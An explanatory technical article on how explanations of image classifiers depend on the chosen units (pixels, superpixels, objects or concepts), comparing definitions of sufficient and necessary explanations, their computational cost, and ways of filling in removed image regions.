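# Choosing the units of explanation for image classifiers: pixels, regions, objects or concepts

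## What is being explained, and why the units must be chosen first

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "ladybug" or "washbasin". Most classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of numerical settings. A training procedure adjusts these settings on example pictures until the network's outputs match the pictures' labels. People don't write the rules such a network uses to tell a ladybug from a leaf beetle, and they can't simply read them off the settings. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to explain how these networks reach their answers. Many of its explanations identify a part of the picture that was enough on its own for the answer "ladybug", or whose removal changes the answer. Someone must first decide what counts as a part, whether a pixel, a region, an object or something more abstract,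 and different choices lead to different explanations of the same answer.

### What goes in and what comes out

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The software library PyTorch distributes a version of ResNet-50, a widely used network, that resizes a photograph, cuts out a central square of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a score for each of 1,000 categories, such as goldfish. The network computes these scores from the square's 150,528 numbers, using about 25.6 million parameters.

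The raw scores have no natural scale. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into positive numbers that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a cat photograph for which a three-class classifier outputs scores of 3.2 for "cat" and 5.1 and −1.7 for the other two classes. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their total gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The class with the largest number is the prediction, and that number is the classifier's confidence in it.

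In this example the classifier is wrong at a confidence of 0.87, so confidence should not be taken as the chance of being right. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises work by Guo and colleagues, who found modern deep networks substantially more overconfident than earlier ones. Minderer and colleagues later found some improvement in vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of square patches. A classifier can also choose a label with little confidence. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) uses a photograph that ResNet-50 labels "ladybug" at 0.46, because every other class scores lower.

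### From a map to a set

The most familiar kind of explanation is the attribution map, a picture that scores each pixel or region by its importance to the classifier's output. *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual reading, in which a positive score means that a pixel's presence supports the class in question and a negative score means that it lowers the confidence. Some methods compute how the class score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Others pass the score backwards through the network and distribute it layer by layer, or cover parts of the picture and measure how the output changes. The resulting maps can differ. For a photograph of a dog and a woman, Wang and colleagues show two maps so different that a viewer may wonder whether the classifier used the woman to recognise the dog.

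*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) argues that importance scores are often ambiguous, since it is unclear what a large gradient or a high importance value implies. A set of pixels is easier to interpret, because one can keep those pixels, remove the others, and check the classifier's output.

Turning a map of pixel scores into a set of pixels requires a cut-off. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, rank the pixels by score and restore them to a blank image, highest first, until the classifier returns the original class. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses the highest threshold at which the pixels scoring above it are enough on their own to get the original class. These sets can be badly fragmented, so the same paper offers a second version that keeps or drops whole patches.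 A patch stays if a large enough share of its pixels passes the threshold. The same map can therefore yield two different explanations solely because the pieces differ in size.

### Units, removal and two plain tests

A unit is one of the pieces into which an image, or the network's representation of it, is divided for an explanation. Each unit is kept or removed whole. The unit space is the full set of units from which explanations are built, such as all pixels, all patches or a list of concepts.

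An image classifier needs a number at every position in the pixel grid, so removing a unit of the image means overwriting it. The replacement is called the fill, and it might be grey or a blurred copy of the original. Wang and colleagues concede that this is an "imperfect analogy" to a condition being absent in logic. The classifier can also respond to the fill itself, such as a black square.

The two tests can pick out different sets. Suppose two lamps light a kitchen, and either one gives enough light to read by. One lamp is sufficient but not necessary, since the other stays on when it is switched off. Reading becomes impossible only when both are off, so the necessary set is the pair. If reading took the light of both lamps, each would be necessary and only the pair would be sufficient.

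A set of units in a photograph is sufficient if the classifier keeps its prediction when only those units remain, and necessary if it loses that prediction when only those units are removed. Exact definitions differ, mainly over what counts as keeping or losing the prediction. Kelly and Chockler run both tests on a photograph that ResNet-50 labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.60. One very small set of pixels, kept alone, still gets "washbasin", but with a confidence of 0.04. A larger set passes both tests. Kept alone, it gets "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.757, higher than for the whole photograph, and when the researchers overwrite it and leave the rest, the label changes to "toilet seat".

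*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) looks for minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the original score. A set is minimal if removing any one of its patches would drop the score below that threshold. The search often finds several such sets in a single photograph, each sufficient on its own.

Both tests apply to sets, so neither can begin until someone chooses a unit space, which defines what the sets contain. The meaning of "smallest" also depends on this choice. A patch of 1,000 pixels is one unit in one space, while forty scattered pixels are forty units in another, so we can't say which explanation is smaller until we choose what to count.

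### One photograph in four unit spaces

A 224 by 224 photograph of a ship in a harbour has 50,176 pixels, and the finest unit space treats each one as a unit. Any region is a set of pixels, so this space rules out no region in advance. Its disadvantage is that a single pixel means nothing to a person.

A segmentation algorithm can group the pixels into superpixels, small connected patches of similar pixels. The popular SLIC algorithm clusters pixels by three colour values and two coordinates (*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, 2025). With 50 clusters, each superpixel covers about 1,000 pixels, such as a stretch of hull, a strip of water or some sky. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, then describes the picture as a list with a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each greyed-out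 one. LIME segments the picture first, and every later step works on the resulting regions (*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, 2026).

Objects and their parts make a much shorter list. For the harbour, it might be hull, funnel, crane, quay, water and sky. Either a person or a model can draw the outlines. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues use the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects, and consider every outline that covers at least 1% of the image.

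To use named concepts, someone writes a list of words, such as "harbour", "bay" and "countryside", and associates each with a pattern in the numbers that the network computes between input and output, rather than with a part of the picture. Removing a concept means editing those numbers until the pattern is gone. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* that "harbour" alone can be a sufficient set for the answer "ship". This is slightly worrying, because a picture can show a harbour with no ship in it.

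If each of n units is either kept or removed, there are 2^n subsets, so each additional unit doubles the number. The table assumes six objects and parts, a list of 20 concepts, and a computer that tests 1,000 subsets a second.

| Unit space | Units | Possible subsets | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 50,176 | a number with 15,105 digits | out of reach |
| Superpixels | 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | about 36,000 years |
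| Named concepts | 20 | 1,048,576 | about 17 minutes |
| Objects and parts | 6 | 64 | under a tenth of a second |

With six units, one can test every combination. With pixels, one has to approximate, as Chockler and colleagues do. Coarse units need less computation but make the explanation less precise. If the classifier depends on a flag and the flag belongs to the unit "hull", the explanation will contain the whole hull. Chockler and colleagues criticize LIME for this, since its explanations can never be finer than the segmentation it starts from, and a crude segmentation brings in irrelevant pixels.

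### The place and the property

Pixels, superpixels and objects all have a position in the picture, so explanations made of them show which parts of the picture the output depends on. Grobrügge and colleagues distinguish where a model "looks" from what it "sees". One can know which pixels the output depends on without knowing which property of those pixels matters.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) examines a network that estimates people's ages. The attribution maps for three faces all highlight the region around the eyes, but the internal features behind the predictions differ. They were large irises and round eyes for the face assigned to ages 3 to 7, and included heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs for the one assigned to 60 and over. Similarly, the map for a bird, the northern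 flicker, highlights the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered. The feature the researchers found most relevant was the dotted texture, which they located mostly on the bird's body.

Some properties have no particular location in an image. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no choice of superpixels can explain it, since the tint is in all of them. Attribution maps can also miss sensitivity to geometric transformations, according to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). Different units can reveal such properties. Kauffmann and colleagues explained models that detect anomalous images in terms of spatial frequencies, and found that the models were sensitive to antialiasing, the smoothing of jagged edges. Schnake, Schöppenthau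 and colleagues (2026) recount that work in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* and conclude more generally that the chosen list of units determines what an explanation can express.

Researchers disagree about whether units should always be things people have names for. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an explanation has to use pieces its audience understands, even if the classifier computes with something else, because nobody can take in hundreds of contributing features. Chockler and colleagues hold that a good explanation reveals the information a classifier uses, whether or not it is intuitive. Accordingly, Kelly and Chockler don't claim that their pixel sets are especially interpretable, since the sets are meant to divide the image by function. If a classifier depends on forty scattered pixels, an explanation in terms of objects will hide that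 fact, but people may not know what to do with an explanation in terms of pixels.

### What the explanations are for

The best-known use of explanations is finding shortcuts, which are cues that go with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Researchers call a classifier that relies on them a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, so the markers predicted it without any information about the lungs. A single explanation may not reveal such a shortcut, so *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cuts images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares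 the rankings of three models over a whole dataset.

Developers also use explanations to debug single errors, but explaining the misclassified image alone can miss the cause. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained to tell sheep from cows on pictures to which the researchers had added a red patch. The network later labelled a sheep "cow" because the photograph lacked the patch, and an attribution map of that photograph could not show this. The researchers found the missing cue only when they examined the training pictures.

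Explanations are useful for comparing models because two classifiers of similar accuracy may depend on different things. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, computed small sufficient pixel sets for 15 classifiers on the same photographs. The average set covered 5 to 8% of the image for ConvNeXt networks and 23 to 25% for the older Inception family. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) found that the location of these sets can also differ between a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt network.

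Explanations also serve the person who has to act on the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to diagnose flu and uses them to decide whether to accept the diagnosis. Grobrügge and colleagues add a legal motive, since the European Union's data protection regulation and its AI Act require transparency. A doctor will probably want different units from a developer who is comparing networks.

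Someone who has to produce or judge such an explanation can first state the test it must pass, then choose how to remove a unit, then choose the units, and finally check that they suit the classifier and the job. The units come third, even though no search can start without them, because the test and the removal method narrow the choice of units. For example, a fill that works tolerably for a patch of sky may fail for scattered pixels, and a concept has no pixels to fill.

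## Stating the test: what counts as sufficient and what counts as necessary

"Keeping the prediction" can mean several things. A classifier may return the same label with a tenth of its former confidence, or return it when the removed parts of the image are filled with grey but not when they are filled with black. Researchers have defined sufficiency and necessity precisely using logic, the theory of causation and probability, but the units that satisfy one definition don't always satisfy another.

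An invented example shows how sufficiency and necessity differ. The photograph of a ship in a harbour has three units: the ship (S), the water (W) and the harbour (H), meaning the quay and its cranes. Each unit can be kept or filled in, which gives eight combinations. Suppose a classifier gives "ship" the following scores.

| Units kept | Units filled in | Score for "ship" |
|---|---|---|
| none | S, W, H | 0.02 |
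| S | W, H | 0.45 |
| W | S, H | 0.30 |
| H | S, W | 0.35 |
| S, W | H | 0.70 |
| S, H | W | 0.75 |
| W, H | S | 0.81 |
| S, W, H | none | 0.92 |

Restoring any unit raises the score. The best pair leaves out the ship, which could happen if the network was trained on photographs in which harbours nearly always contain ships.

### One table, several answers

Write s(A) for the score when the classifier sees only the units in a set A, and U ∖ A for all the units outside A. For a threshold t,

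A is sufficient if s(A) ≥ t

A is necessary if s(U ∖ A) < t

A set that passes one of these tests is minimal if no smaller set inside it passes the same test.

A threshold of 0.5 is a natural choice because the class scores sum to one, so any class above 0.5 must be the top one. No single unit reaches 0.5 but every pair does, so the three pairs are the minimal sufficient sets. Removing one unit leaves a pair, which is still classified as "ship", so two units must be removed to bring the score below 0.5. Every pair is therefore also a minimal necessary set.

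When the threshold is raised to 0.8, water and harbour together are the only pair that passes, so WH is the only minimal sufficient set. Removing the water leaves 0.75 and removing the harbour leaves 0.70, so each of these units is necessary on its own. Removing the ship leaves 0.81, which is enough. The ship is no longer part of any minimal explanation, although the classifier and the photograph are the same.

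At a threshold of 0.4, a minimal set is not always the smallest. The ship alone now passes with 0.45. Water and harbour pass together but not separately, so {S} and {W, H} are both minimal, but only {S} is the smallest. A simple search starts from the whole photograph and drops units one at a time for as long as the score stays high enough. It ends with {W, H} if it drops the ship first and with {S} if it drops the water first. Both sets are minimal, so the one the user sees depends on the order of the search.

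A label usually has several explanations. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern give the example of a cat whose label could rest on the ears and nose, on the tail and hind paws, or on the front paws and fur. A tool that prints one of these sets has picked it from several. A reader shown "water and harbour" at a threshold of 0.5 would be wrong to conclude that the ship is irrelevant, since it belongs to the other two pairs.

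### Guarantees over every possible content

The strictest definitions come from logic, and they involve no fill at all. Let v be the photograph, c its label, N the classifier and F the space of all possible inputs. An abductive explanation is a minimal set A such that

for every x in F: if x_i = v_i for all units i in A, then N(x) = c

The units in A keep their original content, the others may take any content whatever, and the label must survive all of it. Other papers call the same thing a prime implicant explanation or a sufficient reason. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set B such that

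for some x in F: x_i = v_i for all units i outside B, and N(x) ≠ c

Here it is enough that one change to the units in B, with everything else left alone, produces another label.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that each kind of explanation determines the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. If some contrastive set lay wholly outside a set of units A, changing the units in that contrastive set could flip the label while A stayed fixed, so A would not guarantee the label. If A meets every contrastive set, no combination of units outside A can flip the label. The result goes back to work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, and *From Robustness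 to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) describes it as instrumental for listing all the explanations of a prediction.

If each unit in the ship example can contain only the original or the fill, the logical definitions agree with the threshold tests, because restoring a unit never lowers the score. At 0.8 the one sufficient set is {W, H}, and the smallest sets that hit it are {W} and {H}, so these are the minimal necessary sets. At 0.4 the sufficient sets are {S} and {W, H}. To hit both, a set needs the ship and either the water or the harbour, so the minimal necessary sets should be {S, W} and {S, H}. The table confirms this, as the score is 0.35 without ship and water and 0.30 without ship and harbour.

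The duality can also help catch mistakes, including one in the paper that proved it. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate abductive explanations with a decision tree that predicts whether a user reads or skips a text. The tree predicts "skips" for any long text and for a short follow-up by an unknown author. It predicts "reads" for everything else. For a short text by a known author that opens a new thread, the paper gives {short, new} as the only abductive explanation. But two minimal changes lead to "skips": making the text long, or making it a follow-up by an unknown author. Their minimal hitting sets are {short, new} and {short, known author}. The paper omits the second, which is sufficient because the tree predicts "reads" for every short text by a known author.

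The phrase "for every x in F" is very demanding when applied to real pixels. If the ship is a free unit, its place may hold sand, a motorway or a giant ladybug, and the water and harbour would have to produce the label "ship" in every case. Chockler and Halpern observe that a small picture of a cat's head, pasted over arbitrary images, might yield "cat" only for the original image. A set that passes the logical test guarantees the label, but for a photograph it may have to contain most of the picture.

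### Causes, contexts and a fixed fill

Chockler and Halpern use a more adjustable definition, based on the theory of causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. In this theory a context determines the input, so for an image classifier a context is in effect an image. A set of pixel values is an actual cause of the label if it meets three conditions: the image has those values and that label, changing the values would change the label (possibly while some other pixels are held at their actual values), and no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

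An explanation is always relative to a chosen list K of contexts. The set A, with its original content, explains the label c relative to K if it meets these conditions:

1. In every context in K, putting A's original content into the image yields c.
2. In every context in K that already has this content and the label c, at least one unit of A belongs to an actual cause of c, perhaps together with units outside A.
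3. No smaller set inside A meets the first two conditions.
4. At least one context in K has both this content and the label c.

The second condition is the necessity clause. Chockler and Halpern prove that it follows from the other conditions when the units don't influence one another and some change to the input would alter the label. Under these assumptions, an explanation in their sense for an image classifier is a minimal sufficient set, and its strength depends on K. If K contains every possible image, the explanation provides the logicians' guarantee. If K contains only the photograph and partly covered versions of it, the guarantee is much weaker, and Chockler and Halpern think the common tools for image classifiers provide this weaker guarantee.

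Halpern published this definition in 2016, and Chockler and Halpern defend it against a later variant from Mothilal and Tan (2021), *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. The variant requires that in every relevant context some part of the explanation be an actual cause by itself. Suppose all three voters in an election choose a candidate who needs only one vote. No single vote is a cause, because changing it alone would not change the result. Under the variant, the only explanation of the victory is all three votes together. Halpern's definition accepts each vote as an explanation, and for the cat it accepts the ears and nose without requiring the tail and paws. This is closer to ordinary usage, though the variant does capture how much one would have to change to alter the result.

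Chockler and Halpern concede that the assumption that units don't influence one another is generally false for images. For example, if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, the pixels below it should show an eye. The conditions also rarely hold in every context, so they use partial explanations, which come with two probabilities, one for the necessity clause and one for sufficiency. This lets them explain labels such as "no tumour" on a brain scan. A tumour can appear anywhere, so a sufficient set has to cover all the likely sites. They suggest, among other options, a net of pixels that cannot belong to a tumour, spaced more closely than the smallest tumour is wide.

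Kelly and Chockler turn this theory into tests that need only a single run of the classifier each. They choose one fill in advance. A set A is then

sufficient if N(A kept, the rest filled) = c

necessary if N(A filled, the rest kept) ≠ c

complete if it passes both tests

and in each case no smaller set inside A may pass. In the ship example every pair is complete at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.8 only {W, H} is, since it scores 0.81 when kept and leaves 0.45 when removed.

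These tests compare labels and ignore confidence, so a set scoring only 0.04 could pass for "washbasin". Kelly and Chockler therefore require a minimum confidence, set as a fraction δ of the original confidence. The whole ship photograph scores 0.92, so δ = 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.46, which every pair meets and the ship alone just fails to meet. At δ = 0.85 the threshold is 0.782, and {W, H} is the only pair that meets it. At δ = 0.9 only the whole photograph does. Their definition also applies the requirement to the necessity test, where the classifier must be at least that confident in its new prediction after the removal. However, the published algorithm checks only the confidence of the kept set.

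A stricter version requires a sufficient set to keep the label under every fill in a list, rather than under a single fill. Kelly and Chockler prove that if the list covers every possible content, the result is an abductive explanation. One can therefore start with a grey fill and move towards this logical guarantee by adding blur and noise to the list. They see no natural way to do the same for necessity. Contrastive explanations correspond to necessary sets when one starts from the photograph, as a user normally would. Kelly and Chockler equate them with sufficient sets, which is correct only when one starts from the fully covered image.

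### When restoring pixels takes the label away

In the ship table, restoring a unit always helps. A classifier is monotone if restoring more of the original image never takes the prediction away from the original class. If a few pixels are enough for a monotone classifier to predict "ladybug", those pixels and a few more are enough too. Even a sensible network may not be monotone, though the property seems intuitive.

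Kelly and Chockler show that a set of pixels sufficient for a label on its own may not remain sufficient when more of the image is restored. They found a small set of pixels that ResNet-50 labels "ladybug". When they restored a few more pixels (10 according to the figure's caption, 20 according to the text), the label changed to "adolescent newt". ResNet-50 labels the whole photograph "ladybug". The added pixels all came from that photograph of a ladybug, so the classifier was responding to the combination of these fragments with the fill around them.

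Changing two numbers in the ship table makes the classifier non-monotone. Suppose the ship alone scores 0.55, but ship and harbour together score only 0.40, perhaps because a hull next to a quay without water looks more like a warehouse. At a threshold of 0.5, the minimal sufficient sets are now {S} and {W, H}. Removing the water leaves ship and harbour at 0.40, so {W} is necessary by itself, even though it has no unit in common with the sufficient set {S}. This cannot happen with a monotone classifier, because every sufficient set then overlaps every necessary one.

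The hitting-set duality fails as well, since {W} doesn't hit {S}. The duality holds again if a sufficient set must preserve the prediction whichever of the other units are present. The ship alone is then no longer sufficient, because adding the harbour changes the prediction. The minimal sufficient sets become {S, W} and {W, H}, the minimal necessary sets are {W} and {S, H}, and the two collections hit each other as the theorem requires. The theorem therefore applies to definitions that quantify over the free units. Testing with a single fill and then deriving the necessary sets from the sufficient ones relies on monotonicity, which real image classifiers lack.

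Minimality also becomes harder to establish. Under the logical definition, adding units to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, so one can confirm that a set is minimal by removing each unit in turn. With a single fill and a classifier that isn't monotone, removing any one unit may make a set fail the test even though a much smaller subset passes.

### Averages in place of verdicts

A threshold hides the difference between a score of 0.79 and one of 0.02. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* measures distances instead. The content of the missing units comes from a reference distribution, for example other images of the same kind, and the method averages the classifier's output over many draws:

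f_A(x) = average of f(x with A kept and the other units drawn at random)

With A empty, this becomes f_∅, the average output when the classifier knows nothing about x. Two gaps then describe a set A:

sufficiency gap = |f(x) − f_A(x)|

necessity gap = |f_(U ∖ A)(x) − f_∅(x)|

A small sufficiency gap means that A nearly reproduces the original output. A small necessity gap means that without A the output falls almost to the uninformed average, which is a much stricter requirement than a change of label. At a threshold of 0.8, the water counted as necessary because removing it lowered the score to 0.75. But its necessity gap is 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73, so by this measure it is hardly necessary.

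The paper's objective is a weighted sum of the two gaps, with weight α on the sufficiency gap and 1 − α on the necessity gap. The chosen set is the one with the lowest total among those below a size limit. Without the limit, the whole photograph would always be chosen, because both of its gaps are zero. If we read the scores in the original ship table as averages, the pairs compare as follows.

| Pair | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Total at α = 0.5 |
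|---|---|---|---|
| S, W | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.275 |
| S, H | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.225 |
| W, H | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.270 |

Water and harbour come closest to the original score, but removing them leaves the ship, which still scores 0.45. With equal weights, ship and harbour therefore rank first, even though that pair fails the threshold test at 0.8. Water and harbour rank first once α exceeds about 0.71. Neither the photograph nor the classifier determines this weight, so anyone who reports such an explanation should also report α.

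The paper proves that if the total is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap is at most ε/(1 − α). For ship and harbour, both bounds are 0.45, while the actual gaps are 0.17 and 0.28. Because the gaps are distances, they also penalise a set that scores higher than the original. The washbasin pixels that raised ResNet-50's confidence from 0.60 to 0.757 comfortably pass Kelly and Chockler's test, but they would have a sufficiency gap of 0.157 if the same fill were used as the reference.

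Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, use probabilities differently. They define the probability that a condition is sufficient as the share of cases meeting the condition that have the outcome, and the probability that it is necessary as the share of cases with the outcome that meet the condition. These are the precision and recall used to evaluate classifiers. In the ship table, four of the eight rows yield "ship" at a threshold of 0.5. Both rows that contain water and harbour together are among those four, so if all eight rows are equally likely, this pair's probability of sufficiency is 1 and its probability of necessity is 2/4, or 0.5. The other two pairs get the same values, and the three pairs together cover all four "ship" rows.

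The pair {W, H} is necessary in Kelly and Chockler's sense, because removing it from this photograph changes the label, but only half necessary in Watson and colleagues' sense, because the label can also arise without it. Kelly and Chockler's definition concerns the effect of removing something from a particular image, while Watson and colleagues' concerns how many of the ways of getting the label include a given set, which is useful for judging how much a single explanation leaves out.

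Watson and colleagues also connect these measures to Shapley values, a popular way of scoring units. A unit's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when units are added one by one, taken over all possible orders. In the ship example, the values are 0.318 for the harbour, 0.313 for the ship and 0.268 for the water. They sum to 0.90, the difference between the scores of the full picture and an empty one. The top two units, harbour and ship, score 0.75 together, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The water ranks last, yet no set is sufficient at that threshold without it. Mothilal and Tan found a similar mismatch in tables of income and credit data, where the features ranked highest by LIME and the Shapley-based method SHAP were often neither necessary nor sufficient.

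### What the tests cost

Eight runs of the classifier are enough to answer every question above when there are three units, but with thousands of pixels the definitions differ sharply in how much computation they need. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard the logical versions are to compute for networks with yes-or-no inputs. Checking that a set is sufficient is coNP-complete, which means a counterexample is easy to verify once found, but no efficient method is known for establishing that none exists. Finding the smallest number of inputs whose change flips the output is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for that either. Deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k units exists is Σ2p-complete and almost certainly harder, because even a machine that solved every NP problem instantly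 would still have to search through the candidate sets. All three problems can be solved efficiently for a perceptron, which only compares one weighted sum with a threshold.

With a fixed fill, checking sufficiency takes one run of the classifier. Checking minimality is harder, because a set of just 100 pixels has about 1.3 × 10^30 subsets, and without monotonicity any of them might be sufficient. Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a given set is a minimal sufficient, necessary or complete explanation is co-NP-complete, so their algorithm only approximates one, adding ranked pixels in order until the tests succeed. Chockler and Halpern expect such shortcuts to come very close to the exact answer except on very convoluted inputs. The ladybug example is some reason for caution, because a search that adds pixels in one fixed order never examines most of the smaller sets.

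Other researchers keep the guarantee but let each free pixel vary by only a small amount ε around its original value. They use a program called a verifier to prove that no such variation changes the label. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the principle with a tiny network that has three inputs and two classes. The example fixes the second and third inputs and lets the first range from 0 to 1. Passing this range through the network layer by layer shows that class 1 must score between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 always scores higher, so the two fixed inputs guarantee that label. To find a minimal set of fixed inputs, the standard procedure frees inputs one at a time and keeps each one free if the proof still succeeds.

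That takes one proof per input, and each proof can be slow. Bassan and colleagues speed this up by merging neurons that behave alike, so that a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, and from about 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. They also used their verifier to check sets from two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, which test sufficiency on samples. At most 25% of these sets were provably sufficient on any of the three datasets, and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 the figures were 3% and 0%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the faster methods, which weren't designed to give this guarantee, but it shows that passing a sampled test is weak evidence of provable sufficiency.

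*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2026) reports that provably minimal explanations are feasible for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, the simple switching elements that make a network nonlinear. On a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, however, the standard procedure took more than seven hours per CIFAR-10 image and never found a counterexample. Every input in the explanation was therefore there because the verifier had run out of time, and nobody could tell which of them mattered. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, such explanations contained 452 pixels on average.

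Their remedy is to report the undecided pixels separately and let them vary along with the free ones in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same digits, the explanations were about as large as before, averaging 457 pixels, but an average of 207 of those now came with a concrete change that flips the label. The average time per image fell from four hours to about 75 minutes. These averages come from only three images, and the digits' pixels could vary by no more than a quarter of the brightness range. The results therefore show that pixels outside the explanation can change slightly without changing the label, but not whether their content could be removed altogether.

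One can also build the network so that proofs are easier. A neural additive model passes each input through its own small network and adds up the results, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) explains one with only a logarithmic number of proofs. But inputs cannot interact in such a model, and image classifiers rely heavily on interactions. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models with interactions, but finding the smallest sufficient set is then Σ2p-hard again, and existing verifiers still don't scale to state-of-the-art networks. A classifier such as ResNet-50 can therefore be tested only with a fixed fill or an average over a reference distribution, and the results hold only for the fills tried.

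## Removing a unit, and scoring a map by removal

An image classifier has no input that means "absent". A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters across the whole pixel grid, so the pixels of a removed unit must be filled with other values. The result of a removal test therefore depends on the fill as well as on the units, and a change in the output may come from the lost content or from the fill.

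In an example from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of a flatworm photograph, choosing the most important patches, the least important or random ones. ResNet-50 misclassified the picture every time, with answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle". Scattered black squares look a little like a crossword. Taken at face value, these results would mean that all three sets of patches were necessary for "flatworm".

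### What can take a unit's place

| Method | What happens to the removed unit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Black, grey or an average colour covers it | The patch has edges and a shape that can affect the output |
| Blur | A smoothed copy covers it | Coarse colours and shapes survive |
| Noise | Random values cover it | The texture is unlike any photograph |
| Averaging | Many plausible contents take its place in turn | Each content needs another run of the classifier |
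| Generated background | An image generator paints over it | The generator may restore the content or add a new object |
| Token dropping | Its patches never enter the network | It works only for transformers, and only in whole patches |
| Retraining | A simple fill covers it, and the network learns from filled images | The explanation concerns a different network |

Black is a popular choice for replacing removed pixels because inputs near zero seem neutral, at least for a simple model. Jain and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when only part of the image is black, or when the network adds its own constants.

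Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, describe two further problems with constant colours: the new colour may be so close to the old one that the image barely changes, and the outline of a filled region may reveal what was there. They tried eight rules for choosing the colour, from plain black to the average of the neighbouring superpixels, on a photograph of the class "band-aid". LIME did not rank the band-aid first under any of the eight, although the network's gradients suggested that it mattered. The test used a single photograph on which LIME's default fill was known to fail, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

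Blur keeps the broad layout of a picture, so a blurred ship is still a dark shape on the horizon, which might be enough for the classifier to label it. Averaging over many plausible fills avoids relying on any single one, but it requires a way to produce them. Regions copied from other photographs leave seams, and matching the fill to its surroundings requires an image generator.

### Painting in a background

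An inpainting model is a network trained to fill gaps in pictures with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical uses of inpainting, such as replacing lesions with healthy tissue. It also applies the technique to ecological images, where inpainting can remove whole objects.

Lindl and colleagues built inpainting into LIME. Because LIME typically needs about 1,000 altered copies of a photograph for one explanation, they chose LaMa, a fairly small and fast inpainting network. To test realism, they made five altered copies of each of 10,000 photographs and computed the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images lie in a network's internal features. Lower scores are more realistic. LaMa scored 6.7, LIME's average colours scored 30.5, and DeepFill, an older inpainting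 model, scored 56.5, so a generated fill can be less realistic than a flat colour. The distance does not measure whether the original content is gone, and a fill that restored it would score close to zero.

In a photograph of rose hips, the superpixels left a thin rim of the hips outside the mask, and LaMa used the rim to paint the hips back in. When the researchers widened the mask to cover the rim, the hips disappeared. In other examples, widening the mask by 8 pixels made the classifier's confidence drop sharply. But the area removed is then larger than the unit named in the explanation.

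The generator may also add evidence of its own. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, to replace highlighted pixels with plausible alternatives, and tests whether the prediction changes to the classifier's second-ranked class. The method never replaces more than half the image, because beyond that point the generator often produces that class simply by adding another object.

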